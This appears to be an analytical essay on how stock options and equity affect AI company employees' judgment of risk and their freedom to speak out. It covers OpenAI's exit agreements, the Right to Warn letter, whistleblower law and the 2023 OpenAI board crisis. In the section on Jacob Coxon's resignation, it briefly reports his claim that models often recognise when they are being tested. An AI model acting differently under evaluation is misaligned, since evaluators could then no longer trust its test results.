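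Large shareholdings had a milder effect than options. According to BYU News, results for chief executives who owned a lot of stock were "not as lopsidedly negative". The researchers attributed this to shareholders worrying about losses as well as gains.

In a 2013 paper also called *Swinging for the Fences*, Shue and Townsend found a better way to isolate the effect of options. Some companies plan executives' grants in cycles of several years, which causes the value of new options to change for reasons largely unrelated to how much risk the company wants. They treated these changes as close to a random experiment. When the value of new options rose by 10%, the volatility of the company's shares increased by 2% to 6%. Annual volatility of 40%, for example, would rise to about 41% or 42%.

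Most of the extra risk came from borrowing, which is very different from selling an unsafe product. Chicago Booth described the increase as moderate and possibly useful, since executives are often more cautious than their shareholders would like. The study is good evidence that options change behaviour, but it suggests a smaller effect than Sanders and Hambrick's figures do.

Stock options may make executives more cautious once the options have become valuable. Chief Executive's *Stock Market’s Rise May Be Producing Crop of Very Cautious CEOs* reported on a study that separated the wealth executives could still gain from options from the option wealth they had already accumulated. An increase in potential gain from $18 million to $46 million was associated with 33% more strategic risk-taking, while an increase in accumulated wealth from $13.5 million to $42.5 million was associated with 18%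 less. When both increased, risk-taking rose by only 5%.

According to *Chief Executive*, executives with valuable options apparently become preoccupied with protecting them. This fits the earlier calculation that an employee is most tempted before her $44 million is secure. It also suggests that a new grant can restore some of an already rich person's appetite for risk. Executives who could insure themselves against a fall in the share price responded 30% more strongly to potential gains.

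### Option pay and unsafe products

In most of these studies, the people who lost money were shareholders. Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak studied harm to customers in *Throwing Caution to the Wind* (2015). They found that, among companies whose products the US Food and Drug Administration regulates, those whose chief executives received more of their pay in options were more likely to have product safety problems that led to recalls.

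This is probably the business study most relevant to the question about AI. A chief executive sets deadlines and budgets, and a company in a hurry makes more mistakes. It may sell contaminated food or a faulty heart valve, usually without the executive having decided to. An AI executive could similarly create danger by leaving too little time for testing, without approving a system he thinks is unsafe.

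The association was weaker among founders and long-serving chief executives, possibly because they identify with the company and worry about its reputation, so the result may not apply to AI companies whose founders are still in charge. Like Sanders and Hambrick, the researchers could not assign pay at random, and fast-growing companies might both use more options and have more recalls. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of danger, because a careful company may recall a product early and a careless one may never notice the fault.

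NC State summarised research that also links option pay to manipulated earnings and shareholder lawsuits. Manipulating earnings often requires someone to know the real figures, so at least some executives probably respond to options by misleading others rather than deceiving themselves.

### The 2008 financial crisis

Before the financial crisis of 2008, American banks bundled home loans into securities and sold them to investors. When house prices fell and borrowers stopped paying, many of these securities lost most of their value. The evidence on bankers' personal finances is mixed, but much of it counts against the popular explanation that they knew they were creating a disaster and carried on for the money.

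If bankers took reckless risks because they had too little of their own money at stake, banks whose chief executives owned more equity should have done better in the credit crisis. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz tested this in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011). For just under a hundred large American banks, they compared the chief executive's incentives at the end of 2006 with the bank's performance from mid-2007 to the end of 2008.

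"Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis" (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2011) found no evidence that banks did better during the 2008 financial crisis when their chief executives' interests were closely aligned with those of shareholders, and some evidence that they did worse. Banks that paid more in options or cash bonuses did not do worse, which is evidence against the simple explanation that options caused the crisis. The chief executives mostly kept their shares as the crisis approached and lost an average of about $30 million each, which suggests they did not see it coming.

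Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann objected in *The Wages of Failure* (2010) that counting only executives' losses in 2008 leaves out what they had already made. Since 2000, the top five executives at Bear Stearns had together received about $1.4 billion from bonuses and share sales, and the top five at Lehman Brothers about $1 billion. They lost a great deal when their banks collapsed, but these earlier gains still left them very rich.

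Both findings can be true. An executive who has already banked hundreds of millions can afford to take more risk with the rest while sincerely expecting it to grow. Holding on to shares is also ambiguous evidence of belief, because public companies have to disclose their chief executives' share sales and a large sale might frighten investors. A worried chief executive could therefore keep his shares to avoid triggering a collapse.

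Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong avoided this problem in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014) by looking at bankers' private decisions to buy and sell their own homes. They sampled 400 mid-level managers who worked with these securities, mostly from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference, and traced their property transactions in public records. They compared these managers with 400 stock analysts and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property.

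A manager who knew that house prices were about to fall should have sold his home, moved somewhere cheaper or at least put off buying a second home, but the average manager in the sample did none of these. Some groups of managers bought more property especially aggressively from 2004 to 2006, and the managers' homes were worse investments than those of the comparison groups. No bonus depended on these purchases, and buying a house to keep up appearances would have been extremely expensive.

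This suggests that most of the managers in the sample were not knowingly reckless. The value of the securities depended heavily on house prices, and the managers bet their own savings that those prices would hold. They seem to have believed what had to be true for their business to succeed. A manager could still have known that particular loans were fraudulent while expecting house prices to keep rising, so the study doesn't rule out that some were dishonest.

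The housing study also doesn't show that pay created the belief. People who were optimistic about housing may have been more likely to enter the business, and colleagues who thought alike may have reinforced one another's views. The managers' high incomes also made it easier to buy houses, although the comparison with well-paid analysts and lawyers partly controls for this. The lawsuit experiments show that taking a side can distort belief, and the housing study shows that people in an industry with conflicts of interest sincerely held mistaken beliefs, but neither shows that owning shares makes a person underestimate danger.

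### How far the comparison with AI staff goes

The finding that belonging to a side influences judgment is the one most likely to apply at AI companies. Employees hear their own company's arguments every day, and the evidence about whether a model is dangerous is often at least as ambiguous as the testimony about a road accident. But employees can be influenced this way without holding equity. If safety researchers at AI companies gave lower estimates of risk than comparable outsiders, removing their shares might leave most of the difference.

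The research on options is harder to apply to most AI employees because it mostly concerns chief executives, who can change a company's whole strategy in a way those employees can't. Many Anthropic employees' options also behave almost exactly like shares, so the finding that stock ownership led to less lopsided results is more relevant to them than the finding of losses among executives with large option grants.

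The sums are also very different. An adviser in Moore's experiment could gain $5 if the price of E-Settle moved by $10 million. Joan, the invented engineer, loses $889,000 when Anthropic's share price falls by 10%. Nobody can run a laboratory experiment with stakes like hers, and the small experiments don't show how bias grows with money. It might grow a great deal, or loyalty alone might already make people about as biased as they can get. Large sums could also make the conflict so obvious that some people try harder to correct for it, though the advisers' poor sense of their own bias gives some reason to doubt this.

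AI staff also get very little feedback about the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a company thinks the chance of a disaster per release is equally likely to be 2% or 0.2%. After ten releases without a disaster, it should still think there is a 45% chance that the higher figure is right, because ten safe releases are likely either way. Even after 50, that chance should be 29%. A researcher whose shares lead her to favour the lower figure could go her whole career without seeing clear evidence against it.

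Smaller accidents and failed safety tests provide some information sooner, but people can interpret them in their own favour too. Babcock and colleagues doubted that even experienced litigants would correct themselves, because someone who kept losing might blame unfair judges. The managers who bought houses at least learned within a few years that they had been wrong.

An equivalent of the housing study is also hard to find for AI. A banker who expected a crash could protect himself by selling his home, but selling shares wouldn't protect AI staff from extinction. A similar study of them could therefore only reveal what they believe about smaller disasters, and it would need records of who sold and when.

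Participants in the lawsuit experiments had no opinion about the case until they read it, whereas many people joined AI companies already fearing what the technology might do. Someone who has worried about AI for ten years may be harder to reassure than a student who has just read about a lawsuit. But if Moore and colleagues are right about why pay had so little effect, her idealism could also make her more vulnerable to self-deception, because she can't tell herself that she is only there for the money. When her work seems to add to the danger, she has a stronger reason to decide that it doesn't.

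Listing the weaknesses in their own case nearly eliminated the students' bias, so working on AI safety might also offer some protection. But a safety researcher can study the dangers of AI in general, or of a competitor's models, without looking for faults in her own company's position. A closer equivalent to the students' exercise would be to write down, before each release, why her own company's model might cause a disaster.

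## Vesting, exit agreements and the cost of speaking out

If managers ignore a safety researcher's written explanation of why the company's next model might cause a disaster, she can drop the matter, keep arguing internally, resign or go public. Equity can make the last two options very expensive, even if it doesn't affect how dangerous she thinks the model is.

### What a resignation costs

If Joan, the invented engineer, resigns just after Anthropic's first day of trading, she gives up unvested options and RSUs worth about $3.2 million at that day's closing price. She keeps about $6.3 million in vested options and cash from earlier sales. If she waits until her last options vest in January 2027, resigning costs her less than $800,000. She therefore has a strong reason to put off a fight with her managers for two months, during which they might release the model that worries her.

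Even vested options can be hard to keep when an employee leaves before the company goes public. Companies commonly give people who leave about 90 days to exercise their options before they lapse. Suppose Joan had resigned under such a rule in January 2026, with 65,000 vested options. Exercising them would have cost her $33,800. Anthropic had recently valued its shares at $17.66 each, so she would also have had a paper gain of $1.1 million, which tax authorities treat as income for many kinds of option. At a 40% rate, she would have owed about $446,000 in tax on shares she couldn't sell on any public market.

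She could have raised that money from the shares only if the company had included her in a tender offer. In July 2026 Fortune (2026) spoke to a former OpenAI researcher named Ho, who had founded his own company the day before. He still held vested OpenAI shares that he couldn't sell, and he was trying not to think about them. Former employees in his position still depend on the company for a chance to sell.

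The cost of resigning also depends on where an employee goes next. A competitor may replace the employee's unvested shares, but a university, a newspaper or a government department can't. Equity therefore discourages people from leaving to become critics much more than from leaving to build AI somewhere else.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI went further by putting equity that people had already earned at risk. From 2019, its terms required departing employees to sign a general release within 60 days or lose their vested units, its form of equity at the time. The release included a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. In a passage quoted on Simon Willison's blog, the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper wrote that the promise lasted for life and that even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it.

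OpenAI gave some departing employees only seven days to sign their exit agreements. When one former employee declined and hired a lawyer, OpenAI told him that people who didn't sign could not take part in future tender offers. The founding documents of the company that held staff equity also let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero and decide who could sell.

Many companies offer departing staff extra money for signing a release, and someone who refuses loses only that money. OpenAI instead asked departing staff to sign in order to keep equity that had already vested. Someone with $2 million of vested units and no particular complaint would have found it very easy to sign, but would then have been unable to speak out if a complaint arose five years later.

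Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement. He wrote that the equity he expected to lose made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. The New York Times later put that equity at about $1.7 million, so losing it would have left the family with roughly $300,000. On the logarithmic scale used earlier, losing 85% of one's wealth lowers satisfaction by 1.9 units, half of what an employee gains going from $1 million to $45 million.

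Kokotajlo was prepared to give up most of his family's wealth to keep his right to criticise the company, though he said he wasn't yet sure what he would say. His willingness to do so is strong evidence that he wasn't acting for money, and it also shows how much the terms required of him. He still wasn't completely free to speak, because he had accepted confidentiality obligations when he joined.

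Vox published its first article on the agreements on 17 May 2024. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on the long-term risks of AI, had left the company three days earlier. Leike wrote on the day of the article that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", NBC Los Angeles reported.

Sam Altman responded on 18 May, confirming that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He said that OpenAI had never used it and that he hadn't known about it, Hannah Getahun reported for Business Insider. He called it one of the few times he had been genuinely embarrassed running OpenAI. Four days later Vox published leaked documents signed by Altman and other senior executives. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* took Altman's signature as a sign that he had known about the provision.

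Altman signed founding documents dated April 2023 that gave the company broad power over vested equity. He may have signed them without reading them, so his signature doesn't prove that he was lying. Some former staff thought he was. In April 2025, twelve of them asked to take part in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, as Fortune (2025) reported, and one, Todor Markov, said in a court declaration that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew. Markov had by then joined Anthropic, a competitor.

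On 23 May 2024 OpenAI wrote to former employees, that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. This commitment covered Kokotajlo. OpenAI also said it would stop enforcing the non-disparagement clauses and remove them from its standard paperwork. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that this released only "a majority" of past employees, because OpenAI made an exception for mutual clauses, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Senior people are the most likely to have negotiated a mutual clause, so some of those who know the most may still be bound.

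OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked. The statement didn't address how much they could sell or whether the company would invite its critics to take part. That December, about 400 current and former employees could sell shares to the Japanese investor SoftBank at $210 each, according to Goldman (2024). OpenAI therefore still let some former staff sell, but we don't know whether it excluded anyone.

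OpenAI says it never took back anyone's equity, and that may well be true. The threat to do so could work without being carried out, and most of the former employees who received it signed. A standard form was enough to keep them quiet, and the public learned about the form because one person was willing to lose most of his money.

### The Right to Warn letter

Twelve days after OpenAI released its former staff, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Eleven of them had worked at OpenAI or still did. The signatories, who included Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton and William Saunders, argued that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and that insiders are among the few people who can hold them accountable. They asked the companies to commit to four principles:

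- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity;
- to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- to let staff raise concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

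The companies would probably find the fourth principle hardest to accept, because an employee could be wrong about the danger and reveal something useful to a competitor or a criminal. The signatories tried to limit this risk by accepting that staff should first use an anonymous channel if an adequate one exists.

Five former OpenAI employees signed the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" by name. Four current OpenAI employees and two other former ones signed anonymously. The only current employee of any AI company to sign by name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whose parent company, Alphabet, has publicly traded stock that staff can sell without its permission. This pattern is consistent with equity keeping people quiet, although current employees also had jobs and friendships to lose.

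The timing supports this too. Five former employees criticised the industry under their own names within two weeks of OpenAI's promise not to take away their equity. But publicity from the Vox articles may also have encouraged them, so the promise wasn't necessarily why they spoke out.

### The complaint to the SEC

Around the same time, one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint about OpenAI with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. In a letter to the SEC's chair dated 1 July 2024, they asked the agency to act against agreements that discourage employees from raising concerns with regulators, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to give up their right to whistleblower rewards and to get the company's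 consent before disclosing confidential information to the government.

The complaint was an allegation rather than a finding, but such terms would be more serious than a ban on criticism. SEC rules forbid anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, regardless of what that person has signed. On 1 August Senator Charles Grassley (2024) asked Altman how many employees had sought permission to disclose information to federal authorities since 2023, and whether OpenAI had let them. He also asked for copies of any agreements the company had revised.

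### Anthropic's non-disparagement terms

Anthropic also had non-disparagement agreements. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on the forum LessWrong that the company had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity and had been removing them since 1 June, because their routine use conflicted with its mission.

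Neel Nanda signed a non-disparagement agreement when he left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months there. In return for cash, he promised not to criticise the company or reveal the promise. Nanda wrote that he had no equity to lose, and that he later felt he had undervalued his freedom to speak and hadn't seriously considered refusing. After the online discussion began, he asked Anthropic to release him, and it did. He had apparently still been bound by the agreement when he signed the Right to Warn letter a few weeks earlier.

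McCandlish said Anthropic regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that the agreements he had seen were perfectly clear and forbade people from mentioning them. In a follow-up (*All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*), McCandlish did not deny that Anthropic had offered confidential agreements, and said that everyone who had signed one could now say so.

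Anthropic's exit terms were much less coercive than OpenAI's, because refusing them cost a departing employee a severance payment, while refusing OpenAI's could have cost her all her vested equity. But when either kind of agreement is secret, outsiders can't tell whether a former employee who never criticises the company has no complaints or gave up the right to voice them in exchange for money or equity.

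### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic after four months. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He moved to safety research a week before resigning, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also said the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

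Anthropic's stock starts to vest after six months, so he received none. Mills (2026) quoted him in *Scoop* as saying, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." The size of his grant isn't public. If Anthropic had granted him $4 million of stock in May, when investors were paying $58.90 a share, and it vested over four years, the first six months' worth would have been worth about $700,000 at November's offer price. At OpenAI, where new staff no longer have to wait for vesting to start, four months would have earned him a twelfth of a four-year grant.

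Someone who expected a catastrophe within a few years could have waited two months, collected the stock and given it to safety research. Coxon said the financial cost barely affected his decision. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* reported that he called for coordination between companies and possibly a temporary pause in improving models' capabilities. He still has equity in OpenAI, and a pause would probably reduce its value, which makes his warning slightly more credible.

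His evidence was weaker than the reaction to his post might suggest. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but feared it would as the pressure increased. He pointed out that models now often recognise when they are being tested, which makes test results harder to trust. He also said that a sometimes excessive fear of OpenAI and China helps people at Anthropic justify moving faster. He was predicting the effect of incentives he had seen first-hand, and did not accuse the company of any particular wrongdoing.

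Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). He personally put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10% unless there is stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Mint reported that Anthropic had recently promised to put safety ahead of speed where they conflict, but this general statement does not seem to have been a reply to Coxon.

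Hubinger's reply counts against a simple version of the claim that financial incentives keep staff silent, since he was a senior employee of a company about to list and said publicly that its technology might kill everyone. But Anthropic soon gave investors a similar warning in its prospectus, and the offering still sold above the planned price range. Saying that AI in general is dangerous apparently doesn't cost shareholders much. An employee who reported that a particular model had failed a safety test and that managers planned to release it anyway could expect the share price to fall much more.

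### What research on fraud shows

*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (2016), by Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal, studied American companies accused of publishing false accounts. Exposing false accounts usually lowers the share price, so employees who do it reduce the value of any options they hold. The paper found that during the alleged misreporting, the accused companies granted more options to ordinary employees than comparable companies did. Among the accused companies, those that granted more options were less likely to face a whistleblower.

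This is the most direct evidence that equity keeps ordinary employees quiet, but the companies did not grant options at random. A fast-growing company with an inflated share price might grant more options because they are a cheap way to pay people, and its staff might also be less suspicious. The sample also includes only companies that someone eventually accused, so if options keep some frauds hidden for good, the study would miss the companies where the effect is strongest.

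Financial rewards can also encourage employees to speak out. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases brought to light by someone outside management, more than auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). Most of the employees they could identify said they had been fired, quit under pressure or lost responsibilities as a result.

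Under the federal False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can receive between 15% and 30% of the money it recovers. The law covers much of healthcare because the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in industries where such rewards weren't generally available. Healthcare differs from other industries in other ways, but the gap is large and suggests that many people who know about a fraud would report it if doing so didn't ruin them.

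An AI company employee who reports a dangerous release usually has no such reward to offset her losses. A 10% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost Joan $889,000 and her colleagues about $23 billion in total, which gives them a reason to resent her or talk her out of reporting. The fraud studies don't cover that kind of pressure, but few companies have ever had so many employees who could lose so much money because one colleague spoke out.

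Fraud is also easier to recognise than a reckless release. False accounts are illegal, and an investigator can compare them with the real figures. But honest researchers can disagree about how dangerous a model is and how much danger is acceptable. An AI employee can therefore talk herself out of reporting more easily, and her case is harder to prove if she does report.

### What the law protects

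The Right to Warn letter argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many dangerous things an AI company might do are legal. California partly closed this gap with SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or using contracts that prevent such reports. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but doesn't have to show that the company broke any other law.

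The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also give employees an anonymous internal channel for reports. When an employee makes a report, the company must send them monthly updates on its response.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, which leaves out contractors and many of the engineers who build the models. They apply to reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to posts on X or interviews with journalists. They would probably not have protected Coxon, who spent nearly all his time on pretraining, published his warning himself and had no specific violation to report.

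Senator Grassley introduced a broader federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect contractors and former employees as well as current staff, and would cover a company's failure to respond to a serious danger even if the company broke no law. People who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double their lost pay, and companies could not make them sign these rights away. The bill went to a Senate committee and does not appear to have become law.

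Neither measure compensates an employee if her shares lose value. Joan could report a danger, keep her job and win every legal argument, but still lose $889,000 if investors believed her warning and the share price fell.

The SEC's reward programme could more than make up for such a loss. If a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC can pay the whistleblower 10% to 30% of the money it collects. On penalties of $100 million, that would be $10 million to $30 million. But the programme covers violations of securities law, so Joan would qualify only if the company had misled investors, for instance by telling them that a model had passed tests it had failed. Anthropic's listing makes such a case easier to imagine, because a listed company has to publish far more about its business and its risks. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic could already report securities violations to the SEC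 while their companies were private.

### Whether rich employees can afford to leave

A large stake can also make it easier to leave. Kokotajlo expected to lose 85% of his family's wealth, while Joan would lose about a third of hers by resigning in November, just after the listing, and about 8% if she waited until January. On the logarithmic scale, his loss is 1.9 units, and hers is 0.4 in November or less than 0.1 in January. With more than $6 million, she would never need to work again. If money were the only thing keeping worried employees at Anthropic, the listing should make many of them free to leave.

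But leaving doesn't remove the cost of speaking out. If Joan resigns in February and then publishes a warning that lowers the share price by 10%, she loses about as much as if she had stayed, because she still owns most of her stock. She could sell before speaking, but the lock-up spreads her sales through 2027, and by then the model she wanted to warn people about would be old. She would also lose access to new test results on the day she left.

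A rich employee may make better use of her financial independence by staying. She can refuse to approve a release or put an alarming result in writing, knowing that her family will be fine if the company fires her. But new grants can weaken that independence. An employee with $6 million in the bank and another $5 million vesting over four years is freer to leave than Kokotajlo was, but the unvested money still gives her a good reason to stay another year.

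Turnover at Anthropic in 2027 should provide some evidence, since staff will have more cash by then and many early grants will have vested. If worried staff were staying for their equity, departures should rise after the main vesting dates and selling windows, and some of those who leave should criticise the company once they have sold. If many people instead retire without criticising it, that would show only that people often stop working when they can afford to.

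## How shareholding staff and founders influence who controls the company

Employees who threaten to leave together over a decision they dislike can sometimes force out the directors who are supposed to supervise them, because a company can't replace all its researchers at once as easily as it can replace one.

Equity makes a mass threat to resign more likely because it gives people with very different jobs and opinions the same reason to be angry. Suppose 700 employees each hold $2 million of stock, and a board decision would halve its value. Each would lose $1 million, and together they would lose $700 million. Even if they have no votes, they can put pressure on the board because the company is worth little without the people who know how to build its models.

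### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's staff used this power in November 2023. The company had begun as a nonprofit and set up a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money, but the nonprofit's board still controlled everything. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explained that the board's directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, and could dismiss the chief executive or hold back a product even if investors lost everything as a result.

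On 17 November, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo held no equity in the company. The fourth, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, held equity. They also removed Greg Brockman as chair of the board, and he resigned from the company that day.

The board dismissed Altman at a very bad time for the staff's finances, before a planned sale of employee shares had closed. The Information had reported that the investment firm Thrive Capital was leading the purchase at a valuation of at least $80 billion, up from $27 billion in a similar sale around April. Someone whose equity had been worth $1 million in April could expect about $3 million. Investors had little reason to pay the higher price for a company that was losing its leaders.

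By Monday Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had offered to hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group. Employees then sent the directors a letter, warning that they might move to Microsoft too unless the whole board resigned and Altman and Brockman came back. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed it, including Sutskever, who said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

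Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat to resign much more credible. Resigning would have destroyed the value of their own equity, but Microsoft offered each of them a job at matching pay, so the directors could no longer count on self-interest to keep them from leaving.

Altman returned five days after his dismissal. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and two new directors joined him. Microsoft had no seat on the board and the staff had no vote on who sat there, but together with the venture capital investors they had reversed the dismissal. The employee share sale went ahead a few months later.

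### Why employees signed

Toner was hardly neutral about the letter, since the staff had helped to remove her, but she did not attribute it to greed alone. In a May 2024 interview on *The TED AI Show*, she said that people inside OpenAI believed the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned immediately. She said some were about to make a lot of money from the share sale, while others loved their team, cared about their work or didn't want to lose their job. She added that people were afraid to oppose Altman because they had seen him retaliate against others.

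The share sale can't fully explain why employees signed. OpenAI had roughly 375 employees in January 2023, so nearly 400 of the 770 had joined within the year and, because of OpenAI's one-year cliff, had nothing to sell to Thrive. Even if everyone who refused to sign was a newcomer, more than 300 newcomers signed. They did have unvested equity and their jobs to protect.

Money also explains why somebody organised the letter better than it explains why nearly everybody signed it. One more signature among 700 hardly changed the chance of Altman's return. If it raised that chance by a hundredth of a percentage point, it was worth $200 to an employee with $2 million at stake. Someone with $50 million at stake who could raise the chance by ten percentage points by organising the letter would gain $5 million on average. This fits a Business Insider report from that December, which described long-serving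 employees with a lot of equity drafting the letter and calling colleagues late on Sunday night to ask them to sign.

Those calls also suggest peer pressure. An employee who refused to sign would have had to explain herself to colleagues whose wealth was at risk, and avoiding that would have been worth far more than $200 to her. Signing was also easy because the letter said only that employees might leave. The number of signatures therefore probably exaggerates how many employees would have gone to Microsoft.

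The staff also had good reasons to distrust the board, which had given them almost no explanation for dismissing a popular chief executive. In the letter they told the directors that they "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". They also complained that the directors had told managers that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. Sutskever, who had been one of the directors, confirmed in a deposition in October 2025 that Toner had made a remark of this kind. He also testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal either way.

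Jan Leike also publicly called for the board to resign. He may have thought that the board was making things worse. Six months later he left and criticised the company's record on safety, which makes it hard to argue that he wanted Altman back because he didn't care about the danger or would put up with anything for his shares.

Accounts differ on whether safety concerns led to the dismissal, so it was not a clear contest between safety and money either. Emmett Shear, whom the board hired as interim chief executive that weekend, wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. A law firm that OpenAI's new board hired to investigate later blamed a breakdown in trust and ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development. But Toner said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so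 the directors could not know how well those processes were working.

The crisis is therefore strong evidence that employees can defeat a board with full legal authority, but much weaker evidence that they would do so to get a dangerous model released. The directors could not point to a published test result or a specific danger. If they had announced that Altman had hidden a failed safety test, some of the 700 employees might have sided with the board, though their equity would still have given all of them a reason to look for flaws in the test.

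In *The Economist* in May 2024, Toner and McCauley wrote that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives, and called for government regulation. An official who orders a company to delay a release doesn't depend on its staff continuing to work there, although she may face pressure from elsewhere.

### From capped returns to ordinary shares

When Altman was dismissed, OpenAI still capped investors' and employees' returns under its 2019 arrangement. The first outside investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit.

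Such a cap can make an investor very cautious once she reaches it. Further growth earns her nothing, while a disaster could still cost her the $1 billion, so she would accept no risk of disaster if she counted only her own money. But a cap of 100 times the investment is so high that it would rarely have restrained anyone, because until an investor got close to it, she gained from growth like any other shareholder.

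Investors wanted ordinary shares. In 2025 a group led by SoftBank agreed to put up to $40 billion into OpenAI, but could halve the amount if the company did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI had proposed in December 2024 that the nonprofit also give up control. It dropped that proposal in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, but still planned to abolish the profit caps.

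OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, with stock worth about $130 billion and Microsoft with about $135 billion. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, worth about $235 billion, with no cap on their returns.

The foundation can still appoint and remove the for-profit company's directors, and its safety committee can stop a release. The attorneys general also required those directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. This is a strong formal protection, but the directors also had strong formal powers in 2023, and employees now own uncapped stock in a much more valuable company.

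The foundation's own stake also affects its directors' incentives. A 10% fall from the October 2025 valuation would have cost the foundation $13 billion that it could otherwise have given away. The directors wouldn't lose that money personally, so the incentive is weaker than an employee's equity. Still, a director who believes the foundation's grants will cure diseases has an honest reason to dislike anything that lowers the share price.

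### Who controls Anthropic

During the crisis at OpenAI, Anthropic's investors and clients kept asking its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it couldn't, TIME reported. Anthropic's structure has changed a lot since then, and by the time the company listed, that structure divided control between the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the seven founders.

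*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote, which the founders decide through their 50.1% Class F share. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so Christopher Olah's vote counts as much as Dario Amodei's, and Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that any four founders can control it. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, has no say in how it is used. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that if most of the founders can't agree, the share follows the votes of the ordinary Class A stock.

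Anthropic's first confidential draft prospectus didn't include the founders' share and left the trust's right to elect most of the board as the main form of control, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company then asked its shareholders to approve the founders' voting power.

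The trust has places for five trustees. Four were in office when Anthropic went public:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security

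Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. Because they have no financial interest in the company and don't need shareholders to re-elect them, a fall in the share price gives them little personal reason to change their minds.

However, the trust has no role in running the company or setting its strategy. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* pointed out that the trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly. It would have to rely on the directors it elects, some of whom own stock.

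| Decision | Who makes it | Their personal financial interest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing trustees | The existing trustees | None |
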